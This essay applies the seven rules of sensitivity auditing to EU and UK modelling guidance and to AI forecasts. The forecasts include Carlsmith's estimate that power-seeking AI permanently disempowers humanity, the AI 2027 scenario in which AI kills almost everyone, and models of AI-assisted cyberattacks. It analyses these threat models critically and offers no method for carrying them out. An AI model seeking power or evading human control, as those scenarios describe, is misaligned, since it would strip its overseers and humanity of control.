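SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, published *Making sense of science for policy under conditions of complexity and uncertainty* in 2019. Lo Piano and colleagues list it among the impact assessment guidelines that recommend sensitivity auditing, but it is less official than that suggests. Under the EU's Scientific Advice Mechanism, SAPEA reviews the evidence when a commissioner asks for advice, and a separate group of chief scientific advisors then makes recommendations. According to slides by van der Sluijs (2020), who also co-wrote the seven rules, the advisors addressed their opinion mainly to policymakers in the Commission.

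The advice binds nobody. Commissioners may ignore it, no one checks whether modellers have followed it, and those who haven't face no penalty.

### The Commission's Toolbox

Before proposing an important law, the European Commission normally compares the likely effects of the options in an impact assessment. Officials work from a set of guidelines and a much longer Toolbox. Lo Piano and colleagues count the 2021 revision of this guidance among the guidelines that recommend sensitivity auditing. The Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2023) and *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) contain the same passage on it.

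The Commission wants uncertainty analysis, as far as possible, whenever a simulation model supports an impact assessment. It accepts that a full sensitivity analysis may be impractical for a very large model, but modellers should still try to identify what drives their results. Sensitivity auditing is optional. Officials "can" add it when the framing needs closer examination or when stakeholders seriously disagree about what the problem is.

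An example in the Toolbox shows where sensitivity analysis ends and sensitivity auditing begins. Analysts estimate, with 95% confidence, that an accident at a proposed chemical plant would cost between €2 billion and €20 billion. The stock of flammable material accounts for 38% of the variance, engineering variables for 15%, and the weather for most of the rest. A regulator could use this result to limit the stock. But the total includes a value for lost lives, and the model covers people across a border who may have had no say in the plant. If they object to the plant itself, a better estimate of the wind speed will not resolve their objection, and the Commission's condition for auditing applies.

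The Toolbox does not list the seven rules, but it has provisions close to each of them.

| Rule | Closest provision in the Toolbox | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rhetorical use | Avoid "quantification at all costs" where data are too scarce | Advice, as part of auditing |
| 2. Assumption hunting | Record the assumptions in an annex to the assessment | Expected, with an exception for other people's models |
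| 3. Garbage in, garbage out | Use all the available evidence to set the inputs, and report ranges | Advice |
| 4. Sensitive assumptions | Anticipate criticism by third parties | Advice, as part of auditing |
| 5. Transparency | Describe the model in MIDAS, a public inventory | Compulsory for models that contribute substantially to the assessment of options |
| 6. The right sums | Examine how analysts framed the problem | Optional, as part of auditing |
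| 7. Global analysis | Vary all the inputs together | Advice; varying one at a time "can be inaccurate or insufficient" |

Under rule 2, a large exception allows officials who use somebody else's model or method to record only the assumptions specific to their own study and refer readers to a manual for the others. Officials could therefore follow the Commission's instructions and still leave inherited assumptions, like those behind the Dutch power-line estimate, in documents that few people open.

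The advice on discount rates is also hard to reconcile with rule 7. The Commission recommends repeating the calculation with rates at least one percentage point higher and lower. This is useful, but it changes one input by itself, as both sides did in the dispute over the Stern Review.

### Who checks, and when nobody does

The guidelines and some parts of the Toolbox are mandatory for Commission officials, but many of the tools are only advice, which officials should use selectively and with common sense. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the drafts. According to its *RSB Annual Report 2023*, it judges a proposal's evidence, analysis and logic against the guidelines and the Toolbox, but cannot question the political objectives. It can therefore object when a model's results are given without a range, but it has much less room to ask, as rule 6 would require, whether the Commission is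 pursuing the right aim.

A negative opinion from the Board normally sends the draft back for more work. If the second draft also fails, the commissioners can still decide to go ahead.

Even this check does not apply when there is no impact assessment. Under the 2023 edition, officials could already skip one for reasons such as political urgency, if the responsible vice-president agreed and they recorded the exception. In April 2026 the Commission set out a reform of the whole system in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*. According to The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, urgent proposals could get a lighter analysis, or only a "mini" assessment published after the Commission had adopted them. The Board would have no power to judge whether the urgency was justified.

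The European Ombudsman had already found maladministration in how the Commission used urgency exemptions for its first "Omnibus" package, which cut back companies' sustainability duties (EEB, *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?*, 2026). In *By invitation only*, a report for Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object that the revision, still under way in October, leaves decisions on exemptions to a single commissioner. One commissioner already decided them in the main cases, and the more important change is probably that exemptions are becoming a standard route. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups, supported simpler rules but wanted stronger evidence and more democratic scrutiny (EESC, *Better regulation does not mean deregulation*, 2026).

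### The Aqua Book

British guidance on modelling grew out of an expensive mistake. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line after officials found errors in their calculation of how much financial backing each bidder had to provide. They had used a model built for another purpose and had not allowed properly for inflation. A parliamentary committee put the cost to taxpayers at at least £50 million. The Treasury reviewed the models departments relied on and in 2015 published the Aqua Book, a guide to producing sound analysis for government. Government analysts have since worked on a revised edition.

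Under the Aqua Book, analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, open about uncertainty and robust. Much of this overlaps with the seven rules, but the Aqua Book also assigns roles, which the rules do not. One person commissions the analysis and has to be clear about the question, another carries it out, and a third, who did not do the work, checks that the quality assurance was adequate. If the model turns out to be wrong, there should at least be a named official who has to explain why.

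The Aqua Book is guidance, not law. Departments check their own models, and the Treasury's review recommended that the most senior official in each department confirm every year that it had a system for doing so. No outside body has to approve a model before ministers use it. The National Audit Office can investigate afterwards and report to Parliament. In 2022 it found that weaknesses persisted, including in the analysis of uncertainty. The usual penalty for failure is therefore embarrassment after the decision has been made, though that may be a strong penalty for a senior official.

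### What modellers do in practice

The best-known evidence about academic practice is a review of published sensitivity analyses by Saltelli and colleagues (journal version 2019). They examined 280 highly cited papers from a range of disciplines. A paper failed if its authors had not properly explored the possible combinations of inputs, typically because they had varied only one input at a time. The overall failure rate was 42% (nearly 120 papers), and it varied between disciplines.

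The reviewers had long promoted the standard they applied, and a paper that failed it may still have reached the right answer. The sample was also not random, because it consisted of highly cited papers. Other modellers copy such papers, which makes their faults more worrying, but the figure cannot simply be applied to modelling in general. It applies even less to government models, many of which never appear in a journal.

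The European Commission reports that models supported 16% of its impact assessments between 2003 and 2018, and 25% to 30% of those from 2015 onwards. About 120 models contributed. These figures don't show how many of the assessments reported the uncertainty in their models' results, which would be more useful to know.

Overall quality scores are a poor guide to how well impact assessments treat uncertainty in their models. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), reviewed appraisals of 143 impact assessments and found an average score of 3.5, or "satisfactory". The average rose from 3.3 in 2020 and 2021 to 3.8 in 2023, then fell to 3.5 in 2024, when only six assessments appeared. If the earlier share of assessments using models still held, about 40 of the 143 used them. If poor treatment of uncertainty had lowered each of those 40 scores by half a point, the overall average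 would have fallen by only about 0.14, too little to notice.

### The checklist as an instrument

An official could satisfy most of these provisions without learning much about the model. The annex could refer to a manual, the inventory could describe the model, and the results could include a range produced by moving each input up and down by 10%. Every entry could be accurate even if nobody had asked whether the model suits the decision.

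Lo Piano and colleagues point out that the rules of sensitivity auditing overlap, that auditors can change their order and that they may need to return to the same rule several times. Writing about NUSAP, an older scoring system, they argue that the scores matter less than the reflection that scoring prompts. Reflection is probably also what makes an audit worth doing. This makes the method hard to put into official guidance, because a supervisor can check that a form is complete but not that anyone thought about it.

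Auditors may also disagree, and the rules leave them plenty of room to do so. Lo Piano and colleagues (2023) call the third rule "Detect Garbage In Garbage Out" in their general list but "Detect pseudo-science" when they apply it to PISA. The second is a much harsher charge, yet the problem they describe under it is an incomplete margin of error. They also cite research in which different teams analysed the same data and got different results. Auditors judge framing and motives as well as arithmetic, so they are unlikely to agree more often than those teams did.

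The defenders reply that people use an audit to negotiate what a model is worth, so disagreement is part of its purpose. For the modelling itself, they recommend running the analysis in every way an analyst reasonably could have and comparing the results. A government could apply the same idea to audits by commissioning two from people with different sympathies and publishing both. Objections that appeared in both would deserve the most attention. This would work for a public debate, but it would not give the Regulatory Scrutiny Board a threshold for passing or failing what it reviews.

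Participation also takes time. The Commission warns that modelling for an impact assessment can take several months. It suggests extended peer review when setting the probability distributions, a step it says may need significant resources. Post-normal science is meant for urgent decisions, so there is often the least time to assemble an extended peer community where the case for one is strongest.

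The Commission's remedy is to plan early and match the effort to the size of the likely effects. Officials use energy and farming models repeatedly, so a workshop held for one law can improve the model for the next. The remedy is sensible for these models but little help with a new virus.

Finally, official requirements for models don't bind private authors. The Commission can use its contracts to make a consultancy hand over information about a model and agree to its publication, but it can't require this of a company, campaign group or research institute that publishes a forecast at its own expense. Outsiders can audit a model without permission, but only using what its author has disclosed. Defenders of sensitivity auditing examined PISA and the Ecological Footprint this way, largely from published documents. Even if a ministry refuses to rely on a closed model, newspapers can keep quoting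 it.

### The same name for a test of language models

In January 2026, Cyberey, Ji and Evans of the University of Virginia used the term "sensitivity auditing" for something rather different. Their paper, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, cites the 2013 paper on the seven rules and extends the idea to the internal workings of large language models, AI systems that process and generate text. They wanted to know whether such a system relies on a characteristic it should ignore, such as a loan applicant's gender.

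Auditors usually test for bias by changing the text, for example by swapping "he" for "she" in an application and checking whether the answer changes. This can miss bias, because other words in the application may also hint at gender. Cyberey and colleagues instead change the system's internal state. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as gender often corresponds to a particular direction among those numbers, which researchers call a steering vector.

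The auditor first decides where the system will be used and what it must not depend on, and then writes test applications with no explicit mention of gender. A separate collection of texts supplies the steering vector. The auditor then alters the internal numbers for each application:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

h stands for the original numbers, v is the steering vector, and v̂ is v scaled to a length of one. ρ is how far h already leans in the direction of gender. Subtracting ρv̂ makes the application neutral, and adding λv pushes it towards one gender or the other as λ goes from −1 to 1. If the system's assessment of the applicant's credit risk shifts by more than a negligible amount, the assessment depends on gender and the system fails.

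Cyberey and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They consistently found substantial dependence on protected characteristics, even where the text-swapping test had shown little or none. They report that their method had little effect on other relevant variables, which matters because the vector might carry other information along with gender. They also report that a different way of altering the text confirmed risks that the text-swapping test had missed.

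Policy modellers would call most of this sensitivity analysis, carried out inside the system. The early steps consider the setting and the people affected, but only to define what the system should do. A system could therefore pass the steering test and still be a bad way to decide who gets a loan. An auditor following the seven rules would also ask why the bank wanted a language model for this job, who would lose if it was wrong, and whether the bank was right to frame the problem as sorting people into good and bad risks.

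## Estimates of AI catastrophe and of AI's economic effect, examined by the rules

Nobody seems to have published a sensitivity audit of an AI forecast. The nearest use of the term is the steering test by Cyberey and colleagues, which examines the inside of a language model rather than a prediction about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that small teams build the influential forecasting models with little systematic outside review, and calls for independent replication and sensitivity analysis. The audits below are therefore new applications of the seven rules. The people who wrote the rules have not endorsed these audits, and another auditor could reach different verdicts.

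This section examines both alarming and reassuring forecasts, because an audit of only one kind would mostly reflect the auditor's sympathies. The main estimates disagree widely: a 5% chance of catastrophe, a productivity gain of less than 1% in ten years, and economic growth of more than 20% a year.

### Six probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned with such risks. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a credence, or degree of belief, assuming all the earlier premises were true. The table also shows how the estimate changes if every credence moves by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%.

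| Premise | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
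| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

The highest product is about eight times the lowest, although ten percentage points is not a large error in a guess about 2070. The two outer columns only illustrate how a product behaves when all its factors err in the same direction, and are not an uncertainty analysis. The ten-point step is arbitrary, and there is no reason to think Carlsmith was equally unsure of all six premises. The World Health Organization scenario that raised ten probabilities by 10% has the same fault. The columns also don't show how likely either extreme is.

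A crude uncertainty analysis would draw each credence at random from within ten points of Carlsmith's figure, or within five for the last. If the draws are independent, about 95% of the products fall between 3% and 8%, because high draws tend to offset low ones. The two premises at 40% account for about two thirds of the variance, partly because ten points is a larger proportion of a smaller number. Assuming independence likely makes the range too narrow, because someone who underestimates how hard it is to build safe systems will probably also underestimate how much damage unsafe ones do, and the errors compound. Carlsmith found that sampling from ranges narrowed his result somewhat, and warned that this method missed some of these correlations.

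When he entered his own low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He is unusually candid about this, and he satisfies rule 4 because he found the sensitivity before his critics did. But the abstract gives a single figure, 5%, and the range is in a footnote, where people who quote the estimate can easily miss it.

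In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even complete certainty about the first premise would have raised the original product only to 7.9%, so he must have changed his mind about something else too, either a later premise or something outside the argument. His note gives only the new total. The original estimate was much more transparent, because readers could see each credence and the reasons for it and substitute their own.

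Under rule 6, Carlsmith's number covers only part of the danger from AI. He excludes cases where people use AI to seize power for themselves, and he does not compare ways of reducing the risk. He also admits that the people he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for being worried about it, so they fall well short of an extended peer community.

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the first premise looks considerably more likely to be true than it did in 2021. That progress alone is much weaker evidence about the two premises given a 40% probability, which concern how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether people could stop a failure from spreading.

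### Cutting an argument into steps

Breaking a prediction into steps helps people find where they disagree, but it can also lower the resulting probability. Someone who never gives any premise more than 90% can give at most 53% to a conclusion that needs six premises, and at most 12% to one that needs twenty. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who calls it the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

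People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. Carlsmith's fifth premise assumes a world in which AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage and nobody has managed to prevent it. A reader who answers with today's world in mind might say 20% instead of 40%, which would halve the overall estimate. The conclusion may also come true even if a premise fails. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit the premises.

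He defends the method by arguing that using very few steps, or none, can hide how much has to happen. A person asked directly whether AI will take over may picture one vivid story and forget that each part of it could fail. Some events require many conditions, and even if multiplying probabilities biases the estimate, guessing the total may be no better.

The direction of the bias depends on which outcome someone splits up, so pessimists can use this device as easily as optimists. Suppose an author argues that humanity will survive only if six safeguards all work, and gives each an 80% chance. The estimated chance of survival is then 26%, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%.

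Carlsmith also tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. When he restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, he got about 95%. The agreement is only weak evidence because, as he says, he chose the new figures after getting used to the old ones. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, mapping his premises onto a related set of claims with an AI system's awareness of what it is as a separate precondition. A better test would give different versions to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their totals. If the totals differed, the uncertainty analysis should include the number of steps as well as the credences.

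### Less than one per cent in ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu also multiplied a short list of factors, but took them from published research. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain equals the share of tasks affected times the average saving on each.

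MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the first three factors in the table, which multiply to 1.2%. The published figure is about half that because the 27% is a saving on labour costs, which make up about half the cost of the tasks.

| Factor | Value | Basis | Ten-year gain if this factor alone were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job tasks exposed to AI | 20% | A 2023 study of American jobs | 3.3% |
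| Share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A 2024 study of computer vision | 2.9% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | Other studies of AI's savings | 2.4% |
| Labour's share of the cost | about 53% | Implied by the published total | 1.2% |

A 10% error in any factor changes the result by 10%, so the factor with the largest possible percentage error matters most. That is probably the share of tasks worth automating. The study behind it covered only computer vision, and Acemoglu applied its result to AI in general. The share also depends on what AI costs, which changes quickly. Suppose it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, while the exposed share and the saving could each be anywhere from 15% to 50%, all spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The share worth automating then accounts for about 60% of the variation in the gain, which ranges from 0.1% to nearly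 11%. Other auditors would choose other ranges, but they would struggle to justify a figure as precise as 0.66% with any of them.

In the abstract, Acemoglu warns only that the 0.66% estimate may be too high. He used a figure of 0.5% when he defended the estimate to MIT, calling it "better than zero". An auditor would want equal attention to the reasons the estimate might be too low.

The choice of frame affects the result more than any of the factors. If AI affected every task in the economy, and firms could profitably use it for all of them, the same formula would give a gain of about 14% over ten years, or 1.3% a year. The formula can't produce an economic explosion, however many tasks AI can do, because it counts only savings on work that people already do and leaves out new products and faster scientific research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu promises to cover AI's whole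 effect on the economy and then omits the most important channels.

Acemoglu states that his result holds "so long as" AI works through savings and productivity improvements at the level of tasks. Other people tend to leave out this condition when they quote his number, as they do with the assumption behind Imperial College's figure of 510,000 deaths.

### An economy run by a planner

The research group Epoch AI built its model on the assumption that AI will eventually be able to do any task. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced the model, and a technical paper with the same short title, *GATE* (2025), describes its three parts. Investment pays for computing power and better algorithms, which let AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that gives a typical household the most valuable stream of consumption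 over time.

A simplified version of the labour part shows why growth comes so easily. Suppose AI can supply unlimited labour for a share f of all tasks, and the people who used to do those tasks spread themselves evenly over the rest. The economy's effective labour then grows by a factor of

M = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

where ρ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Epoch AI's default value is −0.65, which means that tasks hold each other up to a considerable extent. Even so, effective labour rises 2.5-fold when AI can do 30% of tasks and 5.8-fold when it can do half. If AI could do only the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu's first two factors imply, effective labour would still rise by 13%. The two models therefore differ about what automation does as well as how far it will go. In Acemoglu's calculation an automated task becomes somewhat cheaper, whereas in Epoch AI's model the supply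 of workers for it can grow enormously.

With its default settings, the full model gives economic growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, call such results "far too aggressive to be plausible" in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The model also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital projects that year (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Even if all of that went on AI, it is about a sixtieth of the model's figure.

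Epoch AI's model has three optional assumptions that slow growth: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt how much AI can automate, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three included, growth still reaches 12% a year by the time AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho considered adding more bottlenecks but worried about forcing the model to produce the result they wanted. Under rule 3, they deserve credit for publishing the implausible output instead.

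Potlogea and Ho's use of the model is harder to defend under rule 1. They say it is for qualitative insight, but then treat its results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They cannot fully explain why the model's investment figure is so far above what investors actually spend. Until someone can, readers can't know whether the qualitative lesson would still hold if the model were corrected. Potlogea and Ho are also reassured that critics attack the model from both sides. This doesn't show that the truth lies between them, since both sets of critics may have found real faults.

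The model does well on rule 5. Anyone can change its settings on a public website, and Epoch AI states in the documentation that the outputs are conditional and are not its own forecasts. Epoch AI also warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best investment path, and advises users who get a strange result to change a setting slightly and see whether the result jumps. This is a useful test for bugs, but it is not a global sensitivity analysis. The technical paper encourages other researchers to run systematic sweeps of the parameters, and acknowledges that there is very little evidence for many of the important ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists calibrating the model with real-world data as future work.

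Changing the numbers would still not test the model's structure. The economist Ben Golub praised the framework in a review that Epoch AI published, but warned that many of its qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy. For example, AI that helps experienced workers today might replace them later. Golub also wanted more discussion of the new tasks that may appear as AI takes over old ones. Epoch AI concedes that the model lets software alone replace people at every task, although much of the work would need robots in practice. A user can make ρ much more pessimistic and still get rapid growth, because no value of ρ accounts for the need for robots.

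### The American economy in late 2026

The American economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it. Most of the money spent on building went on imports. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

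Furman's 0.6% measures extra demand from construction and rising share prices, whereas Acemoglu's 0.66% measures how much more an economy can produce with the same resources, so the first figure does not confirm the second. Spread over ten years, Acemoglu's gain would be less than 0.07% a year, too small to detect in national statistics. Weak productivity figures are consistent with his estimate, but also with a larger effect that had barely begun. Two of his inputs are also out of date, because they describe what AI could do, and what it cost, in 2023 and 2024.

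The evidence counts much more strongly against Epoch AI's default run, which projects economic growth of 23% in 2027. Nothing in Furman's account suggests that the economy is about to grow that fast. The broader claim, that growth would accelerate sharply if AI could do a third or half of all work, remains untested.

### Models of harm from misuse

In December 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI published a method for estimating how much harm people could do with AI, and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They estimate these quantities first for a world with little or no AI, and then for AI systems that can pass increasingly hard tests.

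The chance of success is itself a product of steps, each conditional on the ones before, as in Carlsmith's argument. The method can also allow for alternative routes. If there are K independent routes and route k succeeds with probability P_k, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − P_K)

Two routes with a 10% chance each therefore give a combined chance of 19%. This answers the objection that a conclusion may be true even when one premise fails, but only for routes that somebody has listed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) leaves alternative routes out of its cyberattack models to keep the work manageable.

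To save the experts' time, they also did not ask how much AI would help with steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, reasoning that there was little to gain. The gain on any one such step is small, but gains on several steps can compound. If AI raised the success rate of five steps from 90% to 98% each, the chance of completing all five would rise from 59% to 90%.

The estimates come from structured expert consultation. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation takes all its values from one expert, so the values from an expert who is pessimistic about every step stay together in the same run. This keeps some of the correlation between steps that independent draws from Carlsmith's six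 credences would lose.

Nine human experts did this for only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate several experts. On the kind of attack that both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk and were less uncertain than the humans, especially about more capable AI. Under rule 3 this is a warning sign, because a narrow range may only mean that the simulated experts are too alike.

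In two of the nine cases, current AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the shape of the ranges those experts gave. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 5% chance of costing $100 million, so that the average is about $6 million. An estimator who gives a narrow range around $1 million leaves out the $100 million attack and lowers the average by about five sixths, without giving any reason to think attacks have become less harmful.

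Murray and colleagues report full distributions and use a global measure of sensitivity, which neither Carlsmith nor Acemoglu did. They found that all four quantities contribute similarly to the uncertainty. The analysis leaves out how defenders would respond and assumes that attackers can get round the safeguards on AI systems, both of which may make the risk look too high. It also represents rare disasters poorly, which may make the risk look too low. If the tests of AI ability fail to reveal everything a system can do, all nine results will be too low.

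The papers list most of these limitations, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. But they hope regulators will eventually use models of this kind to set limits on expected harm, so their advice may not apply for long.

They would like to test their method by registering predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people do particular tasks. They also suggest comparing the models with records of real attacks, but AI systems and attackers' habits change at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused a trend. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. A rise is consistent with any model that predicts more attacks. Distinguishing a model that predicts twice as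 many from one that predicts ten times as many requires recording the predicted numbers beforehand and counting attacks the same way afterwards.

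## The AI 2027 timelines model, examined rule by rule

In April 2025 a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems overtake human researchers during 2027 and, in the darker of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. Several numerical forecasts accompanied the story. In one of them, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". They meant an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

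In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. titotal did not use the seven rules, but most of the objections fall under one or another of them. The forecasters answered point by point that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025).

### Time horizon as a measure

The model starts from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives an AI a set of software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. An AI's 80% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the AI has an 80% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best public figure was 15 minutes, for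 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 50% horizon is about five times as long, so horizons can be compared only at the same success rate.

METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since the start of 2024, although the second figure came from only a few systems. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls this kind of straight line a great starting point for a forecast.

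METR's human timings have weaknesses. The people METR timed were competent but not the best in their field, and they did not know the code they were working on. On problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. METR also counts only the people who finish. Daniel Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*), pointed out that if only one person in 10,000 can do a task, and that person takes an hour, it counts as a one-hour task.

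The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and often with automatic tests, while much real work has neither. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considers large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Even for these tasks, it estimates that the horizon at 90% reliability is hours or days rather than months, and depends heavily on which tasks are included.

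These weaknesses help explain why the two forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but raised his estimate to 10 years on METR's scale to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real ones. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

### Two curves

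Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's two trends and a faster one from another test. Lifland gave a 45% chance to continued exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months, and the same chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10% to a curve that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

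Write T₀ for the first doubling time and α for the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The first doubling takes T₀, the second T₀(1 − α), the third T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The sum of the first n terms is

T = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total cannot exceed T₀/α. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months and α at 10%, this limit is 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, around the end of 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

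At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's threshold is 250 hours and Lifland's is 20,000. Starting from 15 minutes, the horizon has to double about 10 times to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 16.3 times to reach Lifland's. The table gives the waiting times in months from March 2025. They are calculated here from the published central values, not taken from the simulation, and they leave out the effect of AI on AI research.

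| Shortening of each doubling (α) | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 45 | 73 | None |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% (the model's value) | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. The higher threshold delays the superhuman coder by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by only about eight months on the model's superexponential curve.

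The simulation then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems in-house than they have released. It also speeds up progress as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI. With his inputs, the median date was August 2027.

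### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which skilled people typically score 0.66 after eight hours. The forecasters estimated when AI would score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, and then how long it would take to cross each gap between that level and a superhuman coder. They also published estimates from FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters. The table gives the central estimates in months, assuming AI keeps improving at its 2024 pace.

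| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

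The sums understate the medians, because each estimate has a long upper tail and the tails add up. The simulation draws every gap from a range, and assumes that someone who underestimates one gap has probably underestimated the others. This is better than drawing each gap independently. The simulation gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Only the first gap uses the time horizon curves, so their shape matters less here than in the first method.

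A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that forecasts of this kind have a poor record, because people keep discovering new gaps after AI crosses the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks more obviously fell far short of superhuman coding. The "anything else" category allows for gaps nobody has thought of, but the people estimating its size have the same blind spots as the people who listed the other gaps.

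### Rule 1: the date came before the model

When the AI Futures Project began writing its scenario in early 2024, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median estimate of 2027. METR published its time horizon trend about a year later. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to another year would have required a lot of rewriting, and that the timelines forecast mainly explained the authors' reasoning. By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2030 after he allowed for factors outside the model.

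The scenario's front page disclosed part of this. As a comment under *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* notes, its first footnote said that the authors' medians were somewhat later and that the story showed something like their most likely year. The page also accurately described the scenario as "informed by" trend extrapolations. But a reader who finds a simulation, its code and its charts attached to a story set in 2027 will naturally assume that the simulation produced the date. When *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* was published in April 2025, it carried no general warning that it relied heavily on intuition. One was added in December.

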